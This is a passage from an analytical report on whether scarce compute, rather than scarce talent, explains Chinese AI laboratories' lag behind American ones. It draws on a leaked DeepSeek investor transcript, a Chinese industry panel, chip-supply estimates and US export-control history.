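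Published accounts differ on the size of the lag. In Zhang's account, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and hoped to reduce this to three to six months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a lag of six to 18 months and also names compute, not talent, as the main cause. These ranges, which are estimates rather than measurements, may differ partly because Li's covers China's AI industry and Zhang's covers DeepSeek alone.

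The text is also unconfirmed. The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works, published a translation of selected questions and answers and warned that it came from an unofficial recording that Liang had not confirmed. The transcript seems to be partly machine-generated, since it gives the name of DeepSeek's training software as both "Miles" and "MIS", and the second looks like a speech-recognition error. Sinocism (2026) published another English version, which Anthropic's Claude translated and a human edited. An online outlet had already compiled and lightly edited the Chinese text behind that version.

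There is still reason to think the conversation took place much as described. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May, two months before the leak, that Liang had told investors research would come before commercial products, which is also a main theme of the transcript. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, couldn't verify the text, but their sources said DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports. An outright forgery would more likely have drawn a denial. The transcript's general argument is therefore more trustworthy than its exact wording or numbers.

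Estimates of DeepSeek's chip supply differ widely. In 2024 DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. ChinaTalk contrasted this with industry analyst Dylan Patel's guess that it had more than 50,000 newer Hopper chips, counting access to High-Flyer's clusters. According to the minutes that Zhang saw, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips (the H100 and its relatives), most of them delivered in the previous two months. If that is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. Patel's guess would then have been several times too high, unless the minutes leave out chips that DeepSeek can use but doesn't own.

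Liang also told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips". If the remark is genuine, it is better evidence of a shortage than any general statement about compute, because buying such chips carries legal risks and admitting it to investors adds to them.

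Liang's reported position on money had also changed since 2024. According to Zhang, Liang attributed the gap in resources to both lower investment and the chip restrictions. The largest US models supposedly used about 800 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used to produce each piece of text), compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced models. DeepSeek could not have afforded to train a model of that size even if it had spent the whole funding round on compute.

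The effects of export controls and lack of money are hard to separate. At the Chinese price of about $1 million for a server with eight B300 chips, DeepSeek's $7.4 billion would have bought around 59,000 chips, if that many had been for sale. At the American price of $550,000, it would have bought about 108,000. The controls therefore nearly halved what DeepSeek could buy, but a company with $7.4 billion would have been far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic at either price.

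The minutes also contain a boast that DeepSeek had matched American results with about a twentieth of the compute. This figure isn't directly comparable to the fourfold disadvantage Liang described in 2024, when he was comparing methods at the same moment. A laboratory that reaches a given level 18 months late benefits from 18 months of published progress. If pretraining algorithms for large models improve 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, that progress alone would reduce the compute the latecomer needs to about a quarter of the leader's. The remaining fivefold saving would still be impressive. Some of it might reflect skill, and some might come from not having to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

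Other answers from the meeting suggest that compute is not the only constraint. In The Low Down's translation, Liang describes continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, as the main unsolved problem on the way to human-level general AI. Liang says work on it requires ideas and very few chips. If so, extra compute would help DeepSeek more with catching up to existing models than with finding the next major method, at least until somebody has an idea worth testing at scale.

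High-quality training data was also scarce. Liang reportedly said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers, the staff a laboratory can least easily replace, were labelling data. In one answer he attributed this to money, saying that expert labelling cost as much in China as in the United States and that DeepSeek couldn't spend as much on it as American companies. In another he said the bottleneck was time, because Chinese companies had been working seriously on the problem for only half a year, and that neither more money nor more chips would speed up the work. The answers are hard to reconcile, but both describe a shortage that more chips would not directly relieve.

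Liang also complained that China was spreading its resources thin across far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States had perhaps three. If he is right, some of the compute shortage at any single Chinese laboratory comes from how chips are divided among companies. Mergers could ease that shortage without more chips entering the country, but companies competing for the same customers are unlikely to pool their chips voluntarily.

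### How scarce compute could produce a talent gap

The claim that compute explains the difference in talent is stronger than the claim that compute matters more than talent. Zhang doesn't explain in the summary how Liang thought compute caused the difference, but there are a few plausible mechanisms.

The most convincing argument is that people learn to build frontier models by building them. A researcher who has never run an experiment on thousands of chips has had no chance to learn what goes wrong at that scale. Lin Junyang gave an example at the January 2026 conference in Beijing, according to ChinaTalk's translation. In 2023, Alibaba's Qwen team used a 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments because it didn't have the resources to run all of them on its 7-billion-parameter model. A junior colleague urged Lin to release the smaller model too, because many master's and doctoral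 students lacked the compute for the larger one and needed a model to experiment on to graduate. Students who learn on models that small will graduate with less experience of large ones, however talented they are.

Tang Jie described the same problem among professors. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, another translation of the conference, Tang recalls that a couple of years earlier many professors at Tsinghua University had no GPUs, while companies had tens of thousands. He put the gap between companies and universities at a thousandfold then and about tenfold by early 2026. These are round numbers from memory, but if the trend is real, China's next graduates should have more practical experience than the last ones. The moderator, Li Guangmi, ended the panel by appealing for more compute, so that after three to five years of using it some young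 researchers might become China's equivalents of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

Compute can also attract talent. Researchers with many ideas want to work where there are chips to test them, and if more chips make each researcher more productive, a laboratory with more chips gains more from good hires and can pay more for them. In that case, the best people leave for the laboratories with the most compute, and a chip shortage in China appears as a talent shortage. Liang, however, said in 2024 that DeepSeek attracted able people by working on the hardest problems. DeepSeek also let anyone on the team use its training cluster without asking for approval, an attractive offer to a young researcher that few Chinese start-ups could have made.

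The talent gap may also be partly an illusion, because outsiders judge a team by its models. If a team with a tenth of the chips produces a worse model, observers may conclude that its researchers are worse, even if with more chips the same people would have done as well as anyone.

If Chinese laboratories suddenly got all the chips they wanted, the effect on the talent gap would depend on which explanation is right. If the gap were illusory, it would vanish with the next generation of models. If it came from a lack of practice, it would take years to close, because researchers would first have to make the mistakes that their American counterparts have already made. If it came from researchers being drawn to laboratories with more chips, it would depend on whether American laboratories stayed ahead in compute and on whether researchers could and would move. So even if Liang was right about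 the cause, more chips might not close the gap quickly.

DeepSeek's case is compatible with all this, which limits its value as evidence. Its young local team did original work, so China evidently has researchers who can do it. But according to the introduction to Liang's interview, DeepSeek was also the only company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100 chips in 2024. Its researchers may have become so good because they had more chips to practise on than their peers elsewhere.

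Salaries made up a relatively small share of spending, according to the minutes, and MiniMax's accounts put staff at 15% of its total. A company with that share could pay everyone a third more to attract better people, and its costs would rise by only 5%. That managers haven't done this suggests either that they don't see people as the main constraint or that the people they want can't be hired for a third more. The second explanation is quite possible for the handful of researchers who have led work at frontier scale.

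### The AGI-Next panel

Lin, Tang and Yao compared the two countries at AGI-Next, a conference hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI in three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic. Both translations give this number, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* and OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US* give less than 20%.

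Lin's main reason was compute, both the ten- to hundredfold American lead and the demands of serving customers on the Qwen team's chips. Because of those demands, even a modest chip shortage can do serious damage to research. If, hypothetically, serving customers took 80% of a team's chips and contracts protected that share, losing a tenth of all its chips would halve what the team had left for research. Much also depends on a company's own choices, because Alibaba could free a lot of research compute by serving somewhat fewer customers.

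Lin thought that compute was only part of the explanation. American investors, Lin said, had kept backing early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, while wealthy Chinese would have preferred something safe. Lin also thought that poorer laboratories had an advantage because they must tune their algorithms and hardware to each other. In Lin's view, rich laboratories have little incentive to do so and waste chips on models that turn out to be useless.

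One of Lin's stories suggests that researchers' judgment can also affect the supply of computing power. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked whether AI models would still be Transformers, the design behind today's language models, in three years, the time needed to develop a new chip. Lin couldn't say. The two teams barely understood each other, and Alibaba missed the chance to design chips and models together. Transformers are still the standard, and Lin regrets not having pushed harder. With better foresight from its researchers, Alibaba might have more suitable chips today, although limits on Chinese chip factories may not have allowed it to get them made in quantity.

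Tang was more pessimistic about the present than many people outside China. Tang warned that the gap with the Americans might still be widening, although some observers thought Chinese companies had overtaken them because of their success with open models, which anyone can download. The best American models were mostly closed, so rankings of open models left them out. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) attributes the same worry to several speakers. Tang did not blame chips for the gap. In Tang's view, adding scale still worked but was the dumbest way to make models more intelligent, and the next advance would come from getting more intelligence out of each unit of investment. One would expect this view from the founder of a company that can't outspend OpenAI, but it is also reasonable if returns to scale are falling.

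Yao was the most optimistic of the three and called the odds of a Chinese lead quite high. Chinese companies had copied and then improved on foreign products in manufacturing and electric vehicles, and Yao expected the same in AI. But Yao worried about two structural obstacles. One was hardware, especially lithography and the software for domestic chips. The other was a weak market for business software, where Chinese customers are less willing to pay than American ones. For someone who had just left OpenAI, Yao took a surprisingly mild view of the chip shortage, saying China would need to solve the problem if compute ultimately became the bottleneck.

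Yao gave more weight to how few people were willing to attempt new paradigms. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to lead the next paradigm, Yao chose OpenAI, despite thinking that commercial pressure had made it less willing to experiment. According to Geopolitechs, Yao also said that a lack of imagination was holding back self-learning models, since nobody had yet defined what success would look like. Yao complained that Chinese teams care too much about their public rankings, but made an exception for DeepSeek because it focused on what was right to do and how a model felt to use.

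Yet Yao thought some of the cultural difference would fade with time, and others on the panel believed it was already shrinking. Tang said researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s were much better than their predecessors and that some, including Lin and Yao, now dared to do very risky things. Lin had noticed the same in the youngest members of the Qwen team. If they are right, the shortage of senior research leaders may ease as these researchers are promoted, but only in companies that let them use the chips.

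### Is Chinese talent already comparable?

Some Chinese founders go further and say that the talent gap has closed. Wang Qian, who runs the robotics company Invariant Robot, appeared on the state broadcaster CCTV in January 2026. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, Wang recalls that two or three years earlier everyone asked whether China had far fewer able AI people than the United States, and whether it would be better to start the company there. Wang says that nobody asks this any more, and that most people now accept that China matches the United States in talent density and frontier research but still lags in computing power and semiconductors.

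This testimony suggests that investors and recruits who once doubted that anyone could build a world-class model in China now doubt it less. It doesn't establish that China has a comparable number of people who can direct a frontier training run. Wang's company builds models for robots and takes its language and vision abilities from Qwen, so Wang is not competing with OpenAI for the same specialists.

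Liang reportedly argued in May that any shortage of AI talent was temporary. He said every new industry has one, as happened with website builders and server engineers, and that it passes in two or three years as people train for the work. This is persuasive for engineers who connect models to a company's software, who were part of what the investor had asked about. Liang applied the argument to companies that build models too, but the analogy is weaker there. Universities can teach thousands of people to build websites, while people can learn frontier training only at the few laboratories that have the chips for it.

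### What the speakers stood to gain

All these speakers had interests in what they said. Liang was talking to people whose money DeepSeek wanted, so he had a reason to describe a problem that money can solve. A shortage of chips sounds easier to solve with money than a shortage of original thinkers. Fan and Li report that DeepSeek was seeking further funds partly to expand its computing capacity and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Blaming compute also protects the reputation of the staff, which matters to a company that has to keep them from leaving for competitors.

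But Liang also reportedly told investors that DeepSeek was more than a year behind and that their entire contribution couldn't pay for a model on the American scale, which could have discouraged them from investing. He was speaking privately, so he was not appealing to Washington to loosen the controls. These admissions deserve more belief than the claim that compute explains all differences in talent, which flattered the company and which nobody in the room could check.

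The 2024 interview had a different audience. DeepSeek was not raising money, so Liang did not need to persuade investors that chips were the answer. But the company wanted recruits, and praising young, locally trained researchers was good advertising to them. Any manager would also find it more comfortable to talk about an external obstacle than an internal one. Still, Liang criticised Chinese companies' lack of confidence and organisation at some length in the same interview, so it is unlikely that he was only looking for excuses.

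Lin's complaint about delivery was partly an argument for giving Lin's own team more chips. Alibaba sells computing power to customers, and a technical lead who wants more of it for research has good reason to say publicly how little is left. Yet Lin's 20% figure was bad publicity for Alibaba. Two weeks later, Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, said on a CCTV programme that Chinese models had moved from followers to the global first tier. Alibaba Cloud later published excerpts from that discussion on its own account, so it was close to an advertisement. Lin was speaking to other researchers and had less reason to promote the company.

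Tang's warning about a widening gap is more credible because Tang's company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders would have preferred better news. Tang's request that the government help create room for innovation was more self-interested. Yao's claim that experience of frontier research is rare in China is slightly less credible because Yao was making a first public appearance for Tencent, which had presumably hired Yao for that experience. But Yao was also one of the few people on either side of the argument who had worked in both a leading American laboratory and a Chinese one, and Tencent could have used its profits to buy chips more easily than it could have reduced the risk aversion that Yao considered the larger problem.

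## How much compute China has and how far its models lag

Lin Junyang's estimate that America had ten to a hundred times China's compute was an insider's guess. Outsiders have tried to count the chips and have compared Chinese and American models release by release. These measurements can be used to test whether the compute shortage alone explains China's lag, without relying on anyone's testimony. A given shortage should produce a lag of roughly predictable length, so a longer lag would suggest that something else, such as weak talent, is also slowing Chinese laboratories down.

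### Where China's chips come from

The counts of China's compute use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5. Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed count. It adds up four supply routes and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

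| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' public filings |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on known cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centres |

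Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's compute. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, and then the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China with slower connections between chips. After Washington restricted those too, Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. This figure understates their usefulness, because the H20 moves data to and from memory very quickly. Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at answering users, though much worse at training.

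Legal chip imports have nearly stopped. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Washington and Beijing are both responsible. Kok and colleagues report that Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so the shipment would have increased Zakaria's total by a fifth.

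Two other figures provide a rough check on Zakaria's total. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two estimates were independent, but Corvino's method involves more guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a lower, official Chinese total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, which is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents at the H100's rated speed. Zakaria's figure for chips inside China is more than twice that. The gap may partly reflect chips that Chinese companies added after June 2025 and smuggled chips, which buyers have little reason to report.

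### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 800,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 and a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire used 800,000 for a deliberately high scenario. Epoch AI has since estimated 2025 output at 800,000 and expects 1.5 million in 2026.

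Some of the disagreement is about whether to count dies or finished chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. According to McGuire, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it had too little HBM.

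Huawei also used parts made outside China. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, by McGuire's count. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the number at over two million and says they probably reached Huawei through Sophgo, the Chinese company that was officially TSMC's customer. Engineers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found dies that matched the ones TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and maintains that it followed the rules. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

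An estimate of Huawei's 2025 output based on the capacity of Chinese factories would therefore have been too low, and extrapolating from that output may overstate production in later years. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it expects that year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

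The supply of logic dies is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies. However, Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies at this level of technology worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

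These disputes hardly affect the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI counts Huawei's 1.5 million chips as 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia in 2026. McGuire's aggressive case also gave about 4%. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make only around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

Converting chips by rated speed also overstates Huawei's computing power. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although the gap in their specifications is smaller. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

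### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling through 2025 totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is higher than Zakaria's 452,000 mainly because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips.

Epoch AI estimated the same flow in two ways. For the first estimate, it used indictments and press investigations, which describe cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply chains. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, a figure informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

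The estimate of smuggled compute depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which is unknown. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%. Two alleged schemes, involving servers from Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine tenths of the documented total, so one more discovery of that size would noticeably change the estimate.

Renting chips overseas is probably the largest single route, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. Kok and colleagues report an estimate from the advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supplied about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Zakaria's figures imply 36%. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use overseas chips for large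 training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, inside the data centre, so their distance from China should matter little.

Before Washington restricted remote access in November, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that the overseas compute open to Chinese companies would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is about as much as Huawei would make in 2026 and 2027 together if its output stayed at the 2026 level. (The November rule therefore threatened China's future growth more than its existing stock.)

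### How big the American lead is

The size of the American lead depends on whether one counts all chips ever sold or only recent ones, and whether one includes rented chips in China's total. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Tao cites an Epoch AI figure of 70% for the US share, which would put American compute at 14 million H100-equivalents, five times Zakaria's total for China. Tao also cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

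The gap is much larger when counting only the compute China owns. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. Renting could add over 60% to China's supply, which would reduce the deficit from more than twentyfold to about twelvefold. The gap is also growing. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is larger than everything the leading chip designers sold up to the end of 2025.

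An estimate of a fivefold to twentyfold compute gap between the two countries therefore seems reasonable. The gap between their leading laboratories could be larger or smaller, depending on how each country divides its chips.

### Export controls or lack of money?

Chinese companies might have less compute simply because they spend less on it. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, according to McGuire, and Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Five American companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

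McGuire blames the export controls for this difference too, since a company won't build a data centre that it can't fill with chips. That is plausible, but the controls can't explain all of it. Before they took effect, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, so the rest of the world was already spending three or four times as much on its products. That revenue included chips for video games and other uses, so it only roughly indicates what Chinese companies would spend on AI without the controls.

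The controls also reduce what each dollar buys. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best 2026 chip, assuming Huawei charges around $20,000 for it. The H20 was an even worse deal for training. Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or around $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent before the smugglers' markup. At that price, the same money would have bought about a million H100-equivalents.

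If China spends one-seventh as much and gets 3.4 times less computation per dollar, its compute deficit would be about 24-fold, close to King's figure for ownership. If export controls don't reduce Chinese spending, they account for a factor of 3.4, and removing them would leave a sevenfold deficit. If Chinese companies would spend twice as much without the controls, the controls account for a factor of about seven and lack of money for a factor of 3.5.

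This calculation is crude because capital spending includes buildings and power, and Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad at roughly normal prices. Huawei's chip also roughly matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for serving users. But neither explanation alone comes close to accounting for a twentyfold deficit. Even with unrestricted access to chips, China would probably have much less compute than the United States for some years.

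### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure how far Chinese models lag American ones. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

In July 2025, for example, an Alibaba Qwen model scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about four months earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 that December, about eight months after Gemini reached the same level. DeepSeek's lag is therefore much longer than that of Chinese AI as a whole. The scores are also imprecise. The Qwen score has a margin of error of about three points either way, equivalent to nearly three months of progress at the frontier, which rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's trend.

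More recent measures mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, so the gap between open and closed models does not exactly measure China's lag. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Export controls don't stop Amazon from buying chips, so a company can evidently lag for other reasons.

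The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Developers' choice of benchmarks may explain some of the difference. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A company naturally publishes the tests on which its model does well, and may have trained with them in mind. Tests that an outside institute designs and runs are harder to prepare for.

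The apparent size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in score or in time. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a small difference in score can still represent a lag of several months if the best models score close together.

The lag in months can shrink even when the gap in capability doesn't, because faster-improving leaders open the same gap in less time. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, American companies would need about seven months to gain eight points, so the leading models must have improved faster than that in 2026. Part of the apparent catching up since 2025 may therefore be due to faster American progress.

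All of these measures count from a model's public release, so a company that keeps a finished model to itself for several months looks less advanced than it is.

### How much lag compute alone would cause

Suppose a model's capability depends only on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's compute can then match the leader's current model once algorithms have become 20 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. For a compute deficit of D, the lag in months is

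lag = 12 × ln D / ln 6

This gives 20 months for a twentyfold deficit and 15 for a tenfold one. But the formula assumes that the follower's compute stands still while it waits for better algorithms. If its compute grows g-fold a year, as fast as the leader's, the lag is shorter:

lag = 12 × ln D / (ln 6 + ln g)

Compute for frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. The table applies both formulas.

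| Compute deficit | Lag with fixed compute | Lag with compute growing 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| 20-fold | 20 months | 11 months |

The observed lag of three to seven months is shorter than nearly all of these predictions, so there is no extra delay to attribute to weak talent. If Chinese researchers were much worse than American ones, they would adopt or discover better algorithms later, and the lag should be longer than compute alone predicts.

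This conclusion assumes, among other things, that the national compute deficit also applies to the leading laboratories. If China's best laboratory has a fifth of its American rival's compute, the second formula predicts a six-month lag, which is about what Epoch AI observed through 2025. In that case, a talent shortage would explain little of the lag, but there would also be no sign that Chinese researchers are unusually good.

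The prediction also depends on the sixfold rate. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.5-fold a year for large models would raise the predicted lag for a twentyfold compute deficit to 15 months, even with growing compute, and make Chinese laboratories look even better by comparison.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a follower makes progress only through its own compute and researchers. Distillation lets a laboratory benefit from another developer's compute, which shortens the lag without more chips or better researchers. Training for popular benchmarks would make the lag look shorter than it is. If these two effects take six months off the measured lag, the lag without them would be nine to 13 months, which is close to the predictions for tenfold and twentyfold deficits with growing compute. They would have to take off considerably more than six months before weak talent was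 needed to explain the lag.

Training compute is also a poor predictor of how individual models perform. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen model 4.8 × 10²⁴, about a hundredth as many. Grok came out the same month and scored only two points higher, which is less than two months' progress at the frontier. The fixed-compute formula would predict a lag of about 31 months. Epoch AI calls its Grok estimate speculative, but most of the discrepancy would remain even if the estimate were several times too high. xAI may have used its chips wastefully, or distillation may have helped Alibaba.

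### Getting more out of fewer chips

Chinese laboratories have also reduced the compute their models need. Most of their large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into many small networks, called experts, and routes each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The July 2025 Qwen model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token.

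Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Qwen has 22 billion active parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute implies about 36 trillion tokens. A model that used all 235 billion parameters for every token would need nearly 11 times as much compute to train on the same text. It would probably also be a better model, so the compute saved at equal performance is less than elevenfold.

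Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must hold every expert in case the next token requires it. This is a drawback for China, which is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Developers can respond by spreading the experts over more chips. Epoch AI thinks this could suit Huawei, which makes up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them into one system, if its software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

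Compressed attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. As the model writes, it stores data about every earlier token to avoid recalculating it, and reads all of that data again for each new token. In a long conversation, the data becomes so large that the chip spends much of its time waiting for it to load. DeepSeek's V2 model stores a compressed version, which accounts for its large memory savings. This mainly helps with serving users, but at a company like Alibaba, where customers use most of the chips, more efficient serving could free compute for research.

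These designs can't close the gap by themselves, because American companies can use them too, and on a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek again called access to compute its biggest constraint in its December 2025 technical paper for V3.2, McGuire notes. Moonshot has meanwhile moved to much larger models. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01.

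Final training runs may matter less than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the recent gains in capability had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

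A Chinese laboratory with 20,000 H100s, about what DeepSeek reportedly had in 2026, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months if it got 40% of the chips' rated 16-bit speed. That is slow, and the chips could do nothing else in the meantime, but neither the export controls nor a lack of money would prevent it.

Finding the algorithms takes much more compute than the final training run. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments take nine times as much compute as the final run, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest for OpenAI in 2024, the experiments behind a 10²⁶-operation model would occupy the same 20,000 chips for more than three and a half years. Followers can skip many of these experiments, which may be why Chinese models lag by less than one would expect from the chip counts. A tenfold or twentyfold shortage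 of compute would hurt a laboratory trying to take the lead much more than a lag of a few months suggests.

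## What happened when access to chips or to American models changed

Chinese and American laboratories differ in chips, money, experience and much else, so comparing them at one moment can't isolate the effect of any single input. A sudden change in one input makes its effect easier to isolate. A new export rule, for example, cuts a laboratory's access to chips without immediately changing its researchers, managers or methods. If the laboratory's progress then slows much more than that of laboratories the rule doesn't affect, the loss of chips is the most likely reason.

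A sudden loss of chips could also help show how well researchers can substitute for compute, a question Whitfill and Wu's data left open. The laboratory in the earlier worked example has a twentieth of its rival's compute and the same number of researchers. If it lost 30% of its compute, its research effort would fall by about 29% if σ is 0.5, but by only about 4% if σ is 2.58. Its managers would have to delay or cancel models in the first case, but might barely notice the loss in the second.

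Chinese laboratories have faced sudden changes in their access to chips and American models. The US government has repeatedly changed its chip rules, and in 2026 American AI companies made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

### US chip rules since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. In October 2023 its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and ended legal sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China. Nvidia then sold the H20 there until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for that chip too. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

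In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules further by replacing a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Nvidia received some licences for the more powerful H200, but Kok and colleagues report that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

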